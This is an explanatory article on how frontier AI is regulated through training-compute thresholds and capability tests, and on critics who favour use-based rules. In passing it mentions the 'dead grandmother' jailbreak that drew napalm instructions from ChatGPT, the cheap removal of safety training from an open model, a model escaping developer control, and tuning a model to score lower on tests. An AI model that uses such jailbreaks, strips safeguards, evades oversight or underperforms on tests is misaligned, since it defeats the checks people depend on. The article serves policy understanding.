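# Governing frontier AI through compute thresholds and capability tests: the technical framing and its critics

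## Compute thresholds, capability tests and the laws that use them

Frontier AI regulation consists of the laws, draft laws and company policies aimed at the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Lawmakers who want to place extra duties on these models have to tell them apart from thousands of weaker ones. Since 2023, governments have mostly done this by setting a threshold for the amount of arithmetic used to train a model. They expect developers of models above the threshold to test them for dangerous abilities and act on the results. The European Union and California have laws of this kind in force, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027.

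### Training compute

All of these models are neural networks, programs built from very large sets of adjustable numbers called parameters. To train one, a developer feeds it text split into tokens (words or pieces of words), has it predict the next token, and adjusts the parameters to make the next prediction slightly better. Each addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers in this process is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and a model's training compute is the total number of operations used to train it.

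FLOP in this sense is a count of operations. It is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, a measure of speed that chip makers advertise. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-journal article that explains the case for such thresholds and their limits, likens training compute to the distance a car has driven.

Nobody tallies the operations one at a time. For an ordinary language model a short formula comes close:

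C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making the prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working back through the network to find how each parameter should change takes about four. The formula fits "dense" models, in which every parameter is used to process every token. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and for those P should count only the active ones.

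Suppose a developer trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12), or 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below both the EU threshold of 10^25 and the American threshold of 10^26. A model with 405 billion parameters trained on 15.6 trillion tokens takes about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the EU threshold but well short of the American one. The smaller model would need about 24 trillion training tokens to cross the EU threshold, and the larger would need about 41 trillion to cross the American one.

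The thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 differ by a factor of ten. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research finding that the compute behind notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024. At that pace, a tenfold increase takes about a year and a half.

A developer can also estimate compute from chip use instead of tokens, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, each chip's peak speed, and the share of that peak the chips achieved. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept either method. In one of their examples, a model used 370,000 hours on H100 chips, each with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. The chips achieved half of that peak, so the total was 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. At the same rate, a run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 56 million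 chip-hours, or 20,000 of these chips running day and night for nearly four months.

Under the guidelines, estimates should be accurate to within 30%. That margin is generous near a legal threshold, since the true figure could be slightly above 10^25 when the reported one is 8 × 10^24.

The same model can have somewhat different compute totals under different laws, because the laws differ on what to count. Published estimates usually cover only the final run of pre-training, the long first phase in which the model learns from a mass of general text. Legal definitions include more. Under the EU rules, the European Commission wants providers to count, as a general rule, all compute that adds to the model's capabilities, including compute used to generate synthetic training data that is not public. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. Providers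 do not have to count safety tests, failed experiments or the training of a "parent" model whose outputs are used to teach a smaller one (distillation). The American state laws count the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification, and do not mention synthetic data.

None of these totals includes inference compute, the operations a finished model uses to answer a query or carry out a task. A single answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute used in training, but all the answers from a popular model can together take far more than training did.

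### Capability tests and company frameworks

Compute thresholds alone are not enough, because training compute predicts some things about a model much better than others. More compute lowers a model's prediction error in a smooth, regular way, a pattern researchers call a scaling law. Particular abilities arrive less evenly. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recounts that early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 could do almost no arithmetic, and that performance then rose sharply at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring and that the underlying ability grows gradually. Someone who knows only a model's FLOP count can guess that it is strong, but has to test it to find out whether it can talk an amateur through making a nerve agent.

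A capability test checks whether a model can do a specified dangerous thing. The simplest are sets of exam-like questions, for instance on how to fix a virology experiment that has gone wrong. Others give the model tools and a goal, such as breaking into a practice computer network inside a sealed environment. In "red-teaming", experts spend days or weeks trying to get dangerous help from the model. The most expensive tests compare how far one group of novices gets on a task with the model and how far another gets with only a search engine. That comparison is meant to measure marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what existing tools already make possible. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) advise developers to judge every increase in risk against a suitable base case of this kind.

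So far, AI companies have mostly decided for themselves what to do about the results of capability tests. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen of them committed to publishing how they measure and manage severe risks, and to setting thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. The resulting documents go by various names, and American statutes now call them frontier AI frameworks. Raman and colleagues compared those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and found broad agreement on what to watch for: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and the ability to act autonomously. Some also covered persuasion and, to a degree, deception.

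The central part of a framework is the capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the company promises stronger safeguards. A typical threshold, invented here as an example, would be that "the model can give someone with basic scientific training substantial help towards a biological weapon". The company chooses tests that would show a model approaching that level, and runs them before release and, in some frameworks, at intervals during training. If the model scores far below the threshold, the company can release it with ordinary protections. If it scores close to or above the threshold, the company has to add stronger protections before release, which may include tighter security around the model's weights (the file of trained parameters, which a thief could copy and run), filters that block dangerous requests, and limits on who gets access. If these protections are not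 ready, the company is supposed to hold the model back.

Setting a capability threshold, choosing the tests and deciding what counts as close to the threshold all require judgement. The tests also measure ability rather than danger. A model that could help to build a weapon adds to the danger only if somebody wants the weapon, gets hold of the model and manages all the other steps. Some researchers would therefore prefer a risk threshold, stated as the likelihood and severity of a harm. Capability can at least be tested, though. Raman and colleagues accept that it is an imperfect proxy for risk, but point out that risk estimates for rare or unprecedented disasters rest on debatable assumptions and may yield a range too wide for setting a threshold.

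### The legal thresholds, from 2023 to 2026

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, set the first compute threshold that any government put into effect. It required developers to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. No model on the market at the time had used that much compute. According to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, the first to do so was xAI's Grok 3 in February 2025. President Trump had revoked the order the month before, on 20 January. Three states have since written the 10^26 figure into law.

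The EU's AI Act, which the European Parliament and Council adopted in June 2024, is applied using two compute thresholds. The Commission's guidelines, rather than the Act itself, set the lower one. Under those guidelines, a model normally counts as "general-purpose" if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language or turn text into images or video. Its provider (the Act's word, roughly, for the developer) must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

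The upper threshold marks out general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models. *Article 51* defines this category by "high impact capabilities" rather than compute. Elsewhere, the Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Article 51 presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. A provider can rebut the presumption by showing that its model is weaker than the most advanced ones. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

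The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Companies reserve chips long before a big training run, so the notice can fall due before training ends. Heavier duties follow: evaluating the model, assessing and reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents, and keeping the model secure. Releasing the weights under an open-source licence excuses smaller models from some of the paperwork, but not models above the threshold. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

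Recital 111 of the EU AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes the compute figure as an initial threshold for the European Commission to adjust over time and supplement with capability tests. The Commission calls training compute an imperfect proxy, but the most suitable one available for now. The consolidated text of July 2026 keeps the threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations.

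California came next. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, in September 2024, but signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, a year later. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the text of the law in the legislation archive AGORA, defines a frontier model as a foundation model (one with broad training data, general output and many possible tasks) that took more than 10^26 operations to train. Whoever trains one is a frontier developer. A *large* frontier developer is one whose revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the law's burden falls on these large developers.

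Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report with each new model, covering, for example, its intended uses and any restrictions. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The statute applies the incident-reporting duty to all frontier developers, although *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) describes it as a duty of large developers. Large developers must also write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework that covers ten subjects listed in the statute. These include the capability thresholds the company uses, the safeguards it applies when tests suggest danger, how it weighs test results before release, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, and the risks of using its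 own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

The statute uses compute and revenue to determine which companies have to write a framework, but leaves each company to decide what level of ability is too dangerous and how to test for it. Singer and Phillips-Robins write that the law does not specify standards or methods, but holds the company to those it has chosen. California therefore made the Seoul promise a legal duty without having to settle what a dangerous capability is.

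The statute defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaped the control of its developer or user, or acted without meaningful human supervision to commit a cyberattack or what would be a serious crime if a human did it. The definition applies the idea of marginal risk by excluding information from the model that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form.

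New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California's SB 53 became law. That version covered distilled models and set a $100 million minimum for compute costs. An amendment that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026 replaced most of this with California's definitions. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the law now defines a large developer as one with more than $500 million in revenue, where the earlier text had used compute. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* still differs from California's law in some ways. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California allows 15 days. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement, including a list of major owners, with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and pay a share of that office's costs.

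Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) that it is the first state to require independent audits, a requirement that California's legislators had dropped from an earlier version of SB 53. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an outside auditor every year and give it access to unredacted documents. Neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor reports on the developer's internal controls and its compliance with the framework and transparency duties, but does not have to assess whether the company's capability thresholds are set appropriately. A bipartisan draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would write the 10^26 threshold into federal law and have licensed auditors assess whether a developer's safeguards are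 adequate, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026).

| Law | Trigger | Who is covered | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | More than 10^26 operations | Developers of such models | Report to the federal government on training and safety tests | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | More than 10^25 FLOP (a rebuttable presumption), or designation by the Commission | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Notify the Commission; evaluate the model; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; keep the model secure | Duties apply since August 2025 |
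| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million revenue | Frontier developers; large frontier developers | All: transparency report, incident reports within 15 days. Large: publish and follow a framework, summarise risk assessments | In force |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Same as California | Same as California | As in California, but incident reports within 72 hours; large developers file a disclosure statement | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
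| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | Same as California | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit of large developers | Takes effect 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |

The American definitions are blunter than the European one because they classify a foundation model as a frontier model solely by whether its training used more than 10^26 operations, whatever its capabilities or test results. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions each year and recommend whether to change them. It has to consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it. Those criteria favour something very like a compute threshold, even if the number changes.

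### Model, use, company or people

All of these are model-level rules, meaning that a property of the model triggers them. A use-based rule depends on what someone does with an AI system, such as screening job applicants or deciding on loans, regardless of how much compute went into it. An entity-based rule depends on the company, for example on its spending on AI research. Real laws mix these approaches. California's $500 million test applies to the company, but it matters only once a model has crossed the compute threshold. The EU AI Act has a separate chapter on "high-risk" systems, which it classifies largely by use.

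Frontier laws and use-based laws miss different cases. An employer might rank applicants with a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that marks down people from certain neighbourhoods. No frontier law in the table covers this, because the model is too small, and the harm would not be a catastrophe under the American definitions even if the model were larger. Use-based laws such as Illinois's amended Human Rights Act are meant for such cases. Conversely, a company might train a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP and use it only in its own laboratory, to write code and run experiments. Rules about hiring or lending would not apply, but California's framework duty would if the company were large enough.

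The dispute is about which of these starting points regulation should mainly rely on. Those who start from the model say that its dangerous abilities go with it into every use, and that its developer is the easiest party to find and check. Those who start from use reply that people are harmed in particular places, such as a hospital or a benefits office, often by models far below any threshold, and that laboratory tests reveal little about those places. Others would start from the company, because it makes the decisions about safety and will keep making them whatever the next model's FLOP count. Still others would start from affected communities, the people who bear the consequences of an AI system whether or not they use it, and would give them a say before anyone deploys it. These positions overlap. Raman and colleagues recommend thresholds but warn that sorting risks by capability leaves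 out large-scale discrimination and the erosion of democratic norms. The Center for Data Innovation wants frontier models defined by capability, and agrees that frontier laws are not designed to protect privacy or civil rights. It thinks laws governing how people use AI systems should do that instead.

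## The case for regulating the model

Most of the ideas behind these laws appeared together in *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a July 2023 white paper by 24 authors from universities, think tanks and AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The paper used the word "frontier" for highly capable foundation models that *could* have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, such as helping a non-expert to make a biological weapon or evading human control. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues did not think that any model then in use had such abilities. They wanted duties to apply anyway, because a model might already have spread by the time somebody found out that it was dangerous. In a footnote, they suggested 10^26 FLOP as a rough way to identify these models, and President Biden's executive order used the same figure less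 than four months later.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) proposed that governments set safety standards for developers, collect information about what they were training, and enforce the standards, if necessary by requiring a licence to release a frontier model or even to train one. It reserved licensing for the riskiest activities, and compared it to the certificate an experimental aircraft needs before a test flight. The EU and several American states have since adopted versions of the reporting and testing duties, but not the licence. Scott Wiener, the California state senator behind both SB 1047 and SB 53, wrote in *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (Wiener, 2024) that he had rejected a licensing requirement as too harsh.

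### Why start before anyone uses the model

Defenders of model-level rules expect the gravest risks to come from a handful of very capable models. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article published soon after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, calls these risks "anticipated" because they would come from abilities that no model has yet but that one may soon have. The most capable language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute, so the article advises looking for new dangers in those models first. At the time, it said, a would-be bioweapon maker got little more from a chatbot than from Google. A year later, the premise had support beyond a forecast, as a California State Senate press release on SB 53 cited AI companies' own reports of "concerning capability jumps" across several kinds of threat.

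Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge that small models can be dangerous too. They describe a drug-discovery system that produced more than 40,000 candidate molecules, some of them known chemical weapons, when researchers told it to look for poisons. They left such narrow systems out of their definition because anybody who builds a model to maximise toxicity knows what it is for, and other laws can deal with that person. A general-purpose model is a different regulatory problem because its developer may not know what it can do.

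The developer of a general-purpose model trains it to predict text and finds out afterwards, sometimes long afterwards, what else it has learned. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, a Lawfare article with the same main title as the white paper, Anderljung and Korinek (2024) recall that researchers had had wide access to GPT-3 for nine months before anyone discovered how much it helped to tell the model to think step by step. A hospital or bank that buys access to a model is badly placed to make such discoveries, because it did not choose the training data and often cannot inspect the weights. It can add filters, but people get past them. In April 2023, someone got ChatGPT to explain how to make napalm by having it play a dead grandmother who used to recount the method as a bedtime story. Anderljung and Korinek conclude that developers have to deal with some dangers during training, for example by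 leaving certain material out of the data, because they cannot add safety later.

A dangerous model might also have no outside users. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that a model used only inside the company that developed it could be riskier than a public one, because it may have access to private code and even its own weights. A rule that takes effect when a company puts a product on the market would come too late to address this risk.

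The GPT-3 story complicates this argument because outsiders found the trick after they had been given the model, and tests before release might well have missed it. Anderljung and colleagues accept this. They quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, saying that a company has to deploy a model to a million people before it discovers some of what the model can do. So they also want developers to watch how people use a model after release, repeat the risk assessment when something new turns up, and tighten the safeguards, which works as long as the developer still controls the model.

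### Published weights cannot be recalled

In February 2023, Meta announced a language model called LLaMA and let researchers apply for its weights. Within a week, people had posted the weights on several websites, in breach of Meta's terms. Anderljung and colleagues use the episode to show how quickly a developer can lose control of a model.

Training a leading model in 2023 cost tens of millions of dollars, but running a copy costs very little by comparison, so far more people can misuse such a model than could build one. Copying the file is almost free, and each copy works as well as the original. If the developer trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, someone with a copy can train it to stop refusing. Anderljung and Korinek cite a study in which researchers removed the safety filters from one of Meta's open models for less than $200. Because a single copy needs little computing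 power, Sastry and colleagues expect regulators to find it very hard to locate the machines that run it.

A company that keeps its model on its own servers can patch the model, cut off a customer or withdraw the service when something goes wrong. Once the weights are public, no company or court can do this to every copy. A government can still forbid a particular use, but it has to find the people who break the rule, and those most likely to use a model for a weapon or a large cyberattack are criminals and hostile states. Theft of the weights has the same result as publication, so defenders of model regulation want security rules to apply during training, before any decision about release.

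The irreversibility argument seems the hardest part of the case to answer, though it is sometimes used to claim more than it proves. The LLaMA leak is evidence that weights spread fast, but not that they did harm, and Anderljung and colleagues say that some of their examples of rapid spread may have been benign or even useful. They call open release an important public good for most models. For a frontier model, they suggest something like the practice of security researchers, who keep a newly found software flaw quiet until the manufacturer has had time to fix it. The argument therefore supports testing a model before publishing it, but does not show how many models would fail.

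Wiener's SB 1047 followed the same reasoning. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut a model down only while it was in their possession, since nobody could obey such a rule after that. For an open model, nearly all the protection would have had to come from tests and precautions before release.

### Compute as a first filter

If testing has to come before release, somebody has to decide which models to test. In his veto message, which Transformer quotes, Newsom asked whether regulation should depend on the cost and amount of computation or on a system's actual risks. Defenders of thresholds think regulators need both, first using cost and computation to choose the models and then testing those models for risks.

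Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the most careful account of this two-stage design. They recommend attaching light or provisional duties to measures that are easy to calculate but only loosely related to risk, and heavy duties to measures that take more work but are closely related to risk. Training compute is easy to calculate, so crossing a compute threshold should oblige a developer to notify the regulator, test the model and take a few precautions. The test results should then determine which lasting safeguards the model needs.

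Regulators in other fields already work this way. The US Environmental Protection Agency checks whether the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level before beginning a full ecological risk assessment. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union to assess the systemic risks they pose. The threshold identifies platforms that merit closer scrutiny, although a platform does not become harmful at exactly that size.

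Heim and Koessler list six features that make training compute suitable for this job, including that it tracks capability and is easy to calculate. Developers also know it before training starts, because a run that uses thousands of chips for months has to be planned carefully. Outsiders can check it, since a cloud company can see how much computing a customer has used without seeing the customer's data or the model's design. It is also hard to game. A developer can tune a model to score lower on a particular test without making it less useful, but cutting compute while using the same methods produces a weaker model. Better methods let developers reach the same capability with less compute. Heim and Koessler fairly call this ordinary progress rather than evasion, but a fixed threshold still misses the resulting model.

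The remaining feature is cost. At 2024 prices, Heim and Koessler put the final training run at about $7 million for 10^25 FLOP and $70 million for 10^26, not counting staff or earlier experiments. A start-up is unlikely to spend $70 million on one run by accident. But they also report that the amount of computing a dollar buys doubles about every 2.1 years. At that rate, the $70 million run would cost about $17.5 million a little over four years later, and smaller companies would start to cross the threshold. SB 1047 addressed this by covering only models that had also cost at least $100 million to train.

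Most alternatives to compute thresholds come too late. Regulators can count a model's users only after release, and can test its capabilities only once the model exists. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) says that basing scrutiny on capabilities and risks would be more direct, but that people often learn what a system can do only after its developer has trained or even deployed it. Governments use compute as a stand-in because they need to act earlier.

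This also helps explain why the threshold was set at 10^26. In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (Wiener, 2024), a letter to two investment firms that opposed SB 1047, Wiener defended that number as a way to exclude existing models. No public model had then used that much compute, and developers had already tested the existing ones for highly hazardous abilities. On this reading, the threshold reflects which models had been tested by mid-2024, not an estimate of where danger begins. The weakness is that a developer could later train a better model with the same compute, and nobody would have tested it.

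### The hardware behind the number

A compute total is only a figure in a company's records, but it is useful to a regulator partly because the machines that do the computing are hard to hide. Sastry and colleagues name four properties of computing hardware that make it easier to govern than the other inputs to AI.

Large clusters are *detectable*. A cluster of 20,000 H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and the data centres that house such clusters can cover several football fields. Chips are *excludable*, meaning that their holders can stop other people from using them, and while one customer is using a chip, another cannot. A published algorithm has neither property. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption method. Hardware is also *quantifiable*, because inspectors can count chips and look up their speed.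 Finally, its *supply is concentrated*. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, TSMC made most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only ASML produces, and Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for data-centre graphics processors.

They rate each ingredient, and the finished model, on all four properties:

| Property | Computing hardware | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
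| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These judgements come from people who favour governing compute, but the pattern is plausible. The column for the trained model is the most informative. A trained model is a file that is hard to find and measure, while training it requires a building full of scarce equipment. Sastry and colleagues add that finding a data centre does not reveal what its owner is training there. Regulators would still need the owner to report how customers use the machines, which raises privacy problems.

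### What the filter cannot do

Heim and Koessler call training compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. Models trained with more compute tend to predict text better, models that predict text better tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to pose more risk, but each link is loose. If each had a correlation of 0.8, a figure invented for illustration, and compute affected risk only through this chain, then in a simple linear model the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. That may be good enough for deciding which models to examine, but it would be a poor basis for banning one.

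The last link is probably the weakest, because the harm also depends on two things a compute total doesn't measure: whether defenders can use the model too, and how well hospitals, utilities and governments cope with an attack.

Heim and Koessler would also count less compute than the law does. They recommend measuring only pre-training, although later improvements can add as much ability as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. They say that fine-tuning usually took only about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and that downstream companies repeat it so often that recounting would be impractical. They would rather use capability tests to detect its effects. Transformer, writing after OpenAI had released its reasoning model o1, was less sure than they were that pre-training would remain the main source of ability, and suggested that a threshold could include reinforcement learning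 or even inference compute.

### One model through both stages

Suppose a company plans a model called Heron, with 250 billion parameters, all of them active, and 80 trillion training tokens. The formula gives 6 × (250 × 10^9) × (80 × 10^12), or 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, so the company knows before training starts that Heron will cross the 10^26 threshold. Its next-largest model falls far below the threshold and goes no further in the regulatory process.

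Under the full version of the design, the company now tells the regulator about the training run. Belfield would eventually require it to submit a risk assessment too, like the safety case a nuclear plant operator has to make. The company also tightens security before training begins, because even a half-trained Heron is worth stealing. These requirements apply whether or not Heron is dangerous, which nobody can know yet.

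The second stage begins when training is finished. Testers fine-tune the model, give it tools and try different prompts, rather than just questioning it as it stands, because users and anyone who steals it will do the same. Suppose they find that Heron is no more help with chemical weapons than a search engine, so it needs no special safeguard there. It is very good at finding unknown flaws in software, well above the company's capability threshold. The biology results are unclear, with some testers reporting real help and others very little.

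The company bases its safeguards on these findings. It first gives access to Heron's hacking abilities only to firms that maintain widely used software, so that they can fix flaws before attackers learn of them. It limits the advanced biology functions to vetted researchers while it runs better tests, and it keeps the weights private. Anderljung and Korinek suggest such measures for both fields. Five months after release, an outside researcher finds a way to prompt Heron that makes it much better at planning experiments. The company repeats the biology tests and tightens access again.

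If every test had come back clean, the company could have dropped its provisional precautions and released Heron normally. Wiener's open letter says that a developer whose model shows no extremely hazardous capabilities is "in the clear". The false alarm would have meant some months of testing and paperwork. Missing a dangerous model is worse. For example, a rival might train a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP and, thanks to better data, match Heron at hacking. If the rule were only a 10^26 threshold, nobody would have to test that model. Versions of SB 1047 tried to close this gap by also covering models with capabilities similar to those of models above the threshold. Transformer calls such wording "a bit of a fudge", which is reasonable because somebody would have to test the model to learn that the clause applied to it.

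Defenders disagree about who should have the final say over a model's release. Belfield thinks regulators could eventually decide whether a high-risk model may be released. For the riskiest systems, Anderljung and Korinek would have the developer prove its case and the regulator scrutinize the evidence. SB 1047 left the tests and the release decision to the developer, and allowed the state's attorney general to sue if the developer had been reckless.

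### Sparing the firms downstream

Thousands of companies build products on a small number of models. If each had to test whether the underlying model could help someone make nerve agents, they would repeat the same expensive work, and most lack the staff or access to do it well. Simon Last, co-founder of Notion, a software company that builds on such models, took the opposite side from Lekas on SB 1047 in the Los Angeles Times. He wrote that safety rules for the models start-ups build on would reduce risk across the industry without burdening small developers.

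The compute filter also limits the burden on developers. To use invented figures, suppose that companies release 2,000 new models in a year and that a full set of tests for dangerous capabilities costs $500,000. Testing every model would cost $1 billion, while testing the 20 that used the most compute would cost $10 million. Transformer argues that dropping thresholds and measuring danger directly, as some critics want, would require testing every model, which only the largest companies could afford. The saving is worthwhile only if very few of the other 1,980 models are dangerous, so the argument depends on how well compute predicts danger.

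Anderljung and Korinek admit that extra duties on frontier developers could make the market more concentrated. They want governments to subsidise smaller developers and use antitrust law against the largest.

### "Already illegal"

The main alternative to regulating models is to regulate only what people do with AI. Andrew Ng, the Stanford computer scientist and former Google executive, told KQED that SB 1047 would not make AI safer because it regulated hypothetical risks of the technology instead of the concrete risks of its applications. Wiener replied in a podcast interview, *State Senator Scott Wiener on His Controversial AI Bill, SB 1047* (Frazier, Wiener and Patja, 2024). He said that the law should of course punish people who use AI to do terrible things, but that it should also require developers to make a model less likely to shut down the power grid if they can reasonably do so.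 He added that some of the people who told him to regulate applications were also fighting the bills that did so.

Wiener's allies made the sharper argument. Ari Kagan of Economic Security Project Action, which sponsored the bill, spoke alongside him at a town hall covered in Transformer's *Wiener: SB 1047 is 'not looking to cover startups'*. Kagan pointed out that the disasters the bill was meant to prevent were already illegal, and that this would not deter a terrorist group planning one. Last similarly wrote that cyberattacks and biological weapons are already against the law, and that SB 1047 would add a way to prevent the harm.

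This reply is good when the culprit cannot be deterred and the damage cannot be undone. It is much weaker when an employer's hiring software discriminates, because a court can identify the employer, order it to stop and make it pay. Prevention also requires that developers can foresee misuse and guard against it. Paul Lekas, of the Software & Information Industry Association, argued in the same newspaper that developers cannot anticipate every misuse, and that no accepted technical standards exist for measuring the risk.

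California eventually enacted a milder form of prevention, SB 53. In *Sen. Scott Wiener on California Senate Bill 53* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025), Wiener describes it as largely a transparency law. He describes SB 1047 as a liability law, under which a developer that skipped its safety testing could have been held liable if something went wrong.

Few defenders want compute thresholds to do everything. Heim and Koessler say that most requirements in a full system of AI regulation should not depend on training compute. They would deal with bias in hiring, education and public services mainly through rules on those uses, and apply copyright and privacy rules to general-purpose models of every size. Transformer considers thresholds a poor tool against racial bias and non-consensual sexual images. Belfield says his proposals would be much less compelling if scaling laws began to fail,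 or if developers learned to spread training across many sites or manage with far less compute. Anderljung and Korinek acknowledge that smaller models, perhaps with open weights, could come to dominate, in which case regulators might have to shift their attention to how people use them.

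## The case that safety depends on where and how a model is used

Critics of model-level rules want regulators to focus on how a model is used, because the same model can be harmless in one setting and do serious damage in another.

Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, made an early and influential case for this view in *AI safety on whose terms?*, a 2023 editorial in *Science*. Britain had recently put £100 million into a taskforce on foundation models, and the big AI companies were reportedly spending heavily on safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from existing products. Lazar and Nelson argued that AI safety's technical agenda could not answer the critical questions about advanced AI, and that only a sociotechnical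 approach could truly limit its dangers, present or future.

A sociotechnical approach studies a technology together with the people, organisations and incentives around it. *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* (2024), a reading list from the American research institute Data & Society, starts from the premise that a technology's safety always depends on bureaucracy, human labour, social conventions and power as well as on its design. Suppose two benefits offices use the same software to flag suspicious claims. In one, a caseworker phones the claimant before doing anything. In the other, payments stop automatically and an appeal takes six months. The software makes the same mistakes in both offices, but they do much more harm in the second, where a wrongly flagged claimant could lose their home.

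According to Valenzuela and Harding (2024), in *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, Lazar told a meeting at Stanford that the best hope was to combine technical work with an equally good understanding of incentives and power. His claim is about the knowledge that safety requires, so a legislature could accept it and still place every duty on developers. Two computer scientists at Princeton make an argument that bears more directly on whom to regulate.

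### What the model has to go on

In *AI safety is not a model property* (March 2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that, with a few exceptions, asking whether a model is safe requires first specifying the context in which it will be used.

Their main example is phishing, which means sending emails that trick people into giving up passwords or opening harmful files. In their own small tests, language models wrote persuasive phishing emails tailored to a particular person from public information. Such an email might say that a project deadline is close and ask the recipient to open an attachment. Only the attachment is malicious, and the attacker never shows it to the model. Honest people send emails that read the same way, so the only sure way to stop a model from writing phishing emails is to stop it from writing emails at all.

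If an attacker's requests look exactly like honest ones, a rule that refuses 90% of the attacker's requests also refuses 90% of the honest ones. A more capable model would do no better, because the requests don't contain the information needed to tell them apart. This problem differs from the more familiar one of "jailbreaking", or tricking a model into breaking its rules. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers may eventually fix jailbreaks, but that would not stop a phishing attacker whose requests look honest.

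They see the same pattern in disinformation and bioterrorism. A propagandist can have a model summarise true news stories accurately and add the misleading context afterwards. Research they cite found that true but misleading material on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false material did. A would-be bioterrorist mostly needs help with ordinary laboratory work, such as growing cells without killing them, so a model would have to refuse all bioengineering requests to guarantee that it never helped one.

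The biology example is weaker than the phishing one. Anybody might want an email about a deadline, but few people have an innocent reason to ask some of the questions involved in making a biological weapon, and those few can usually prove who they are. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes sorting a model's answers into risk categories, such as advanced virology, and releasing them only to users with matching credentials, such as a post at a research institution. The credentials would supply the missing context from outside the model. A similar system would not work for phishing, because nobody needs a credential to write to a colleague.

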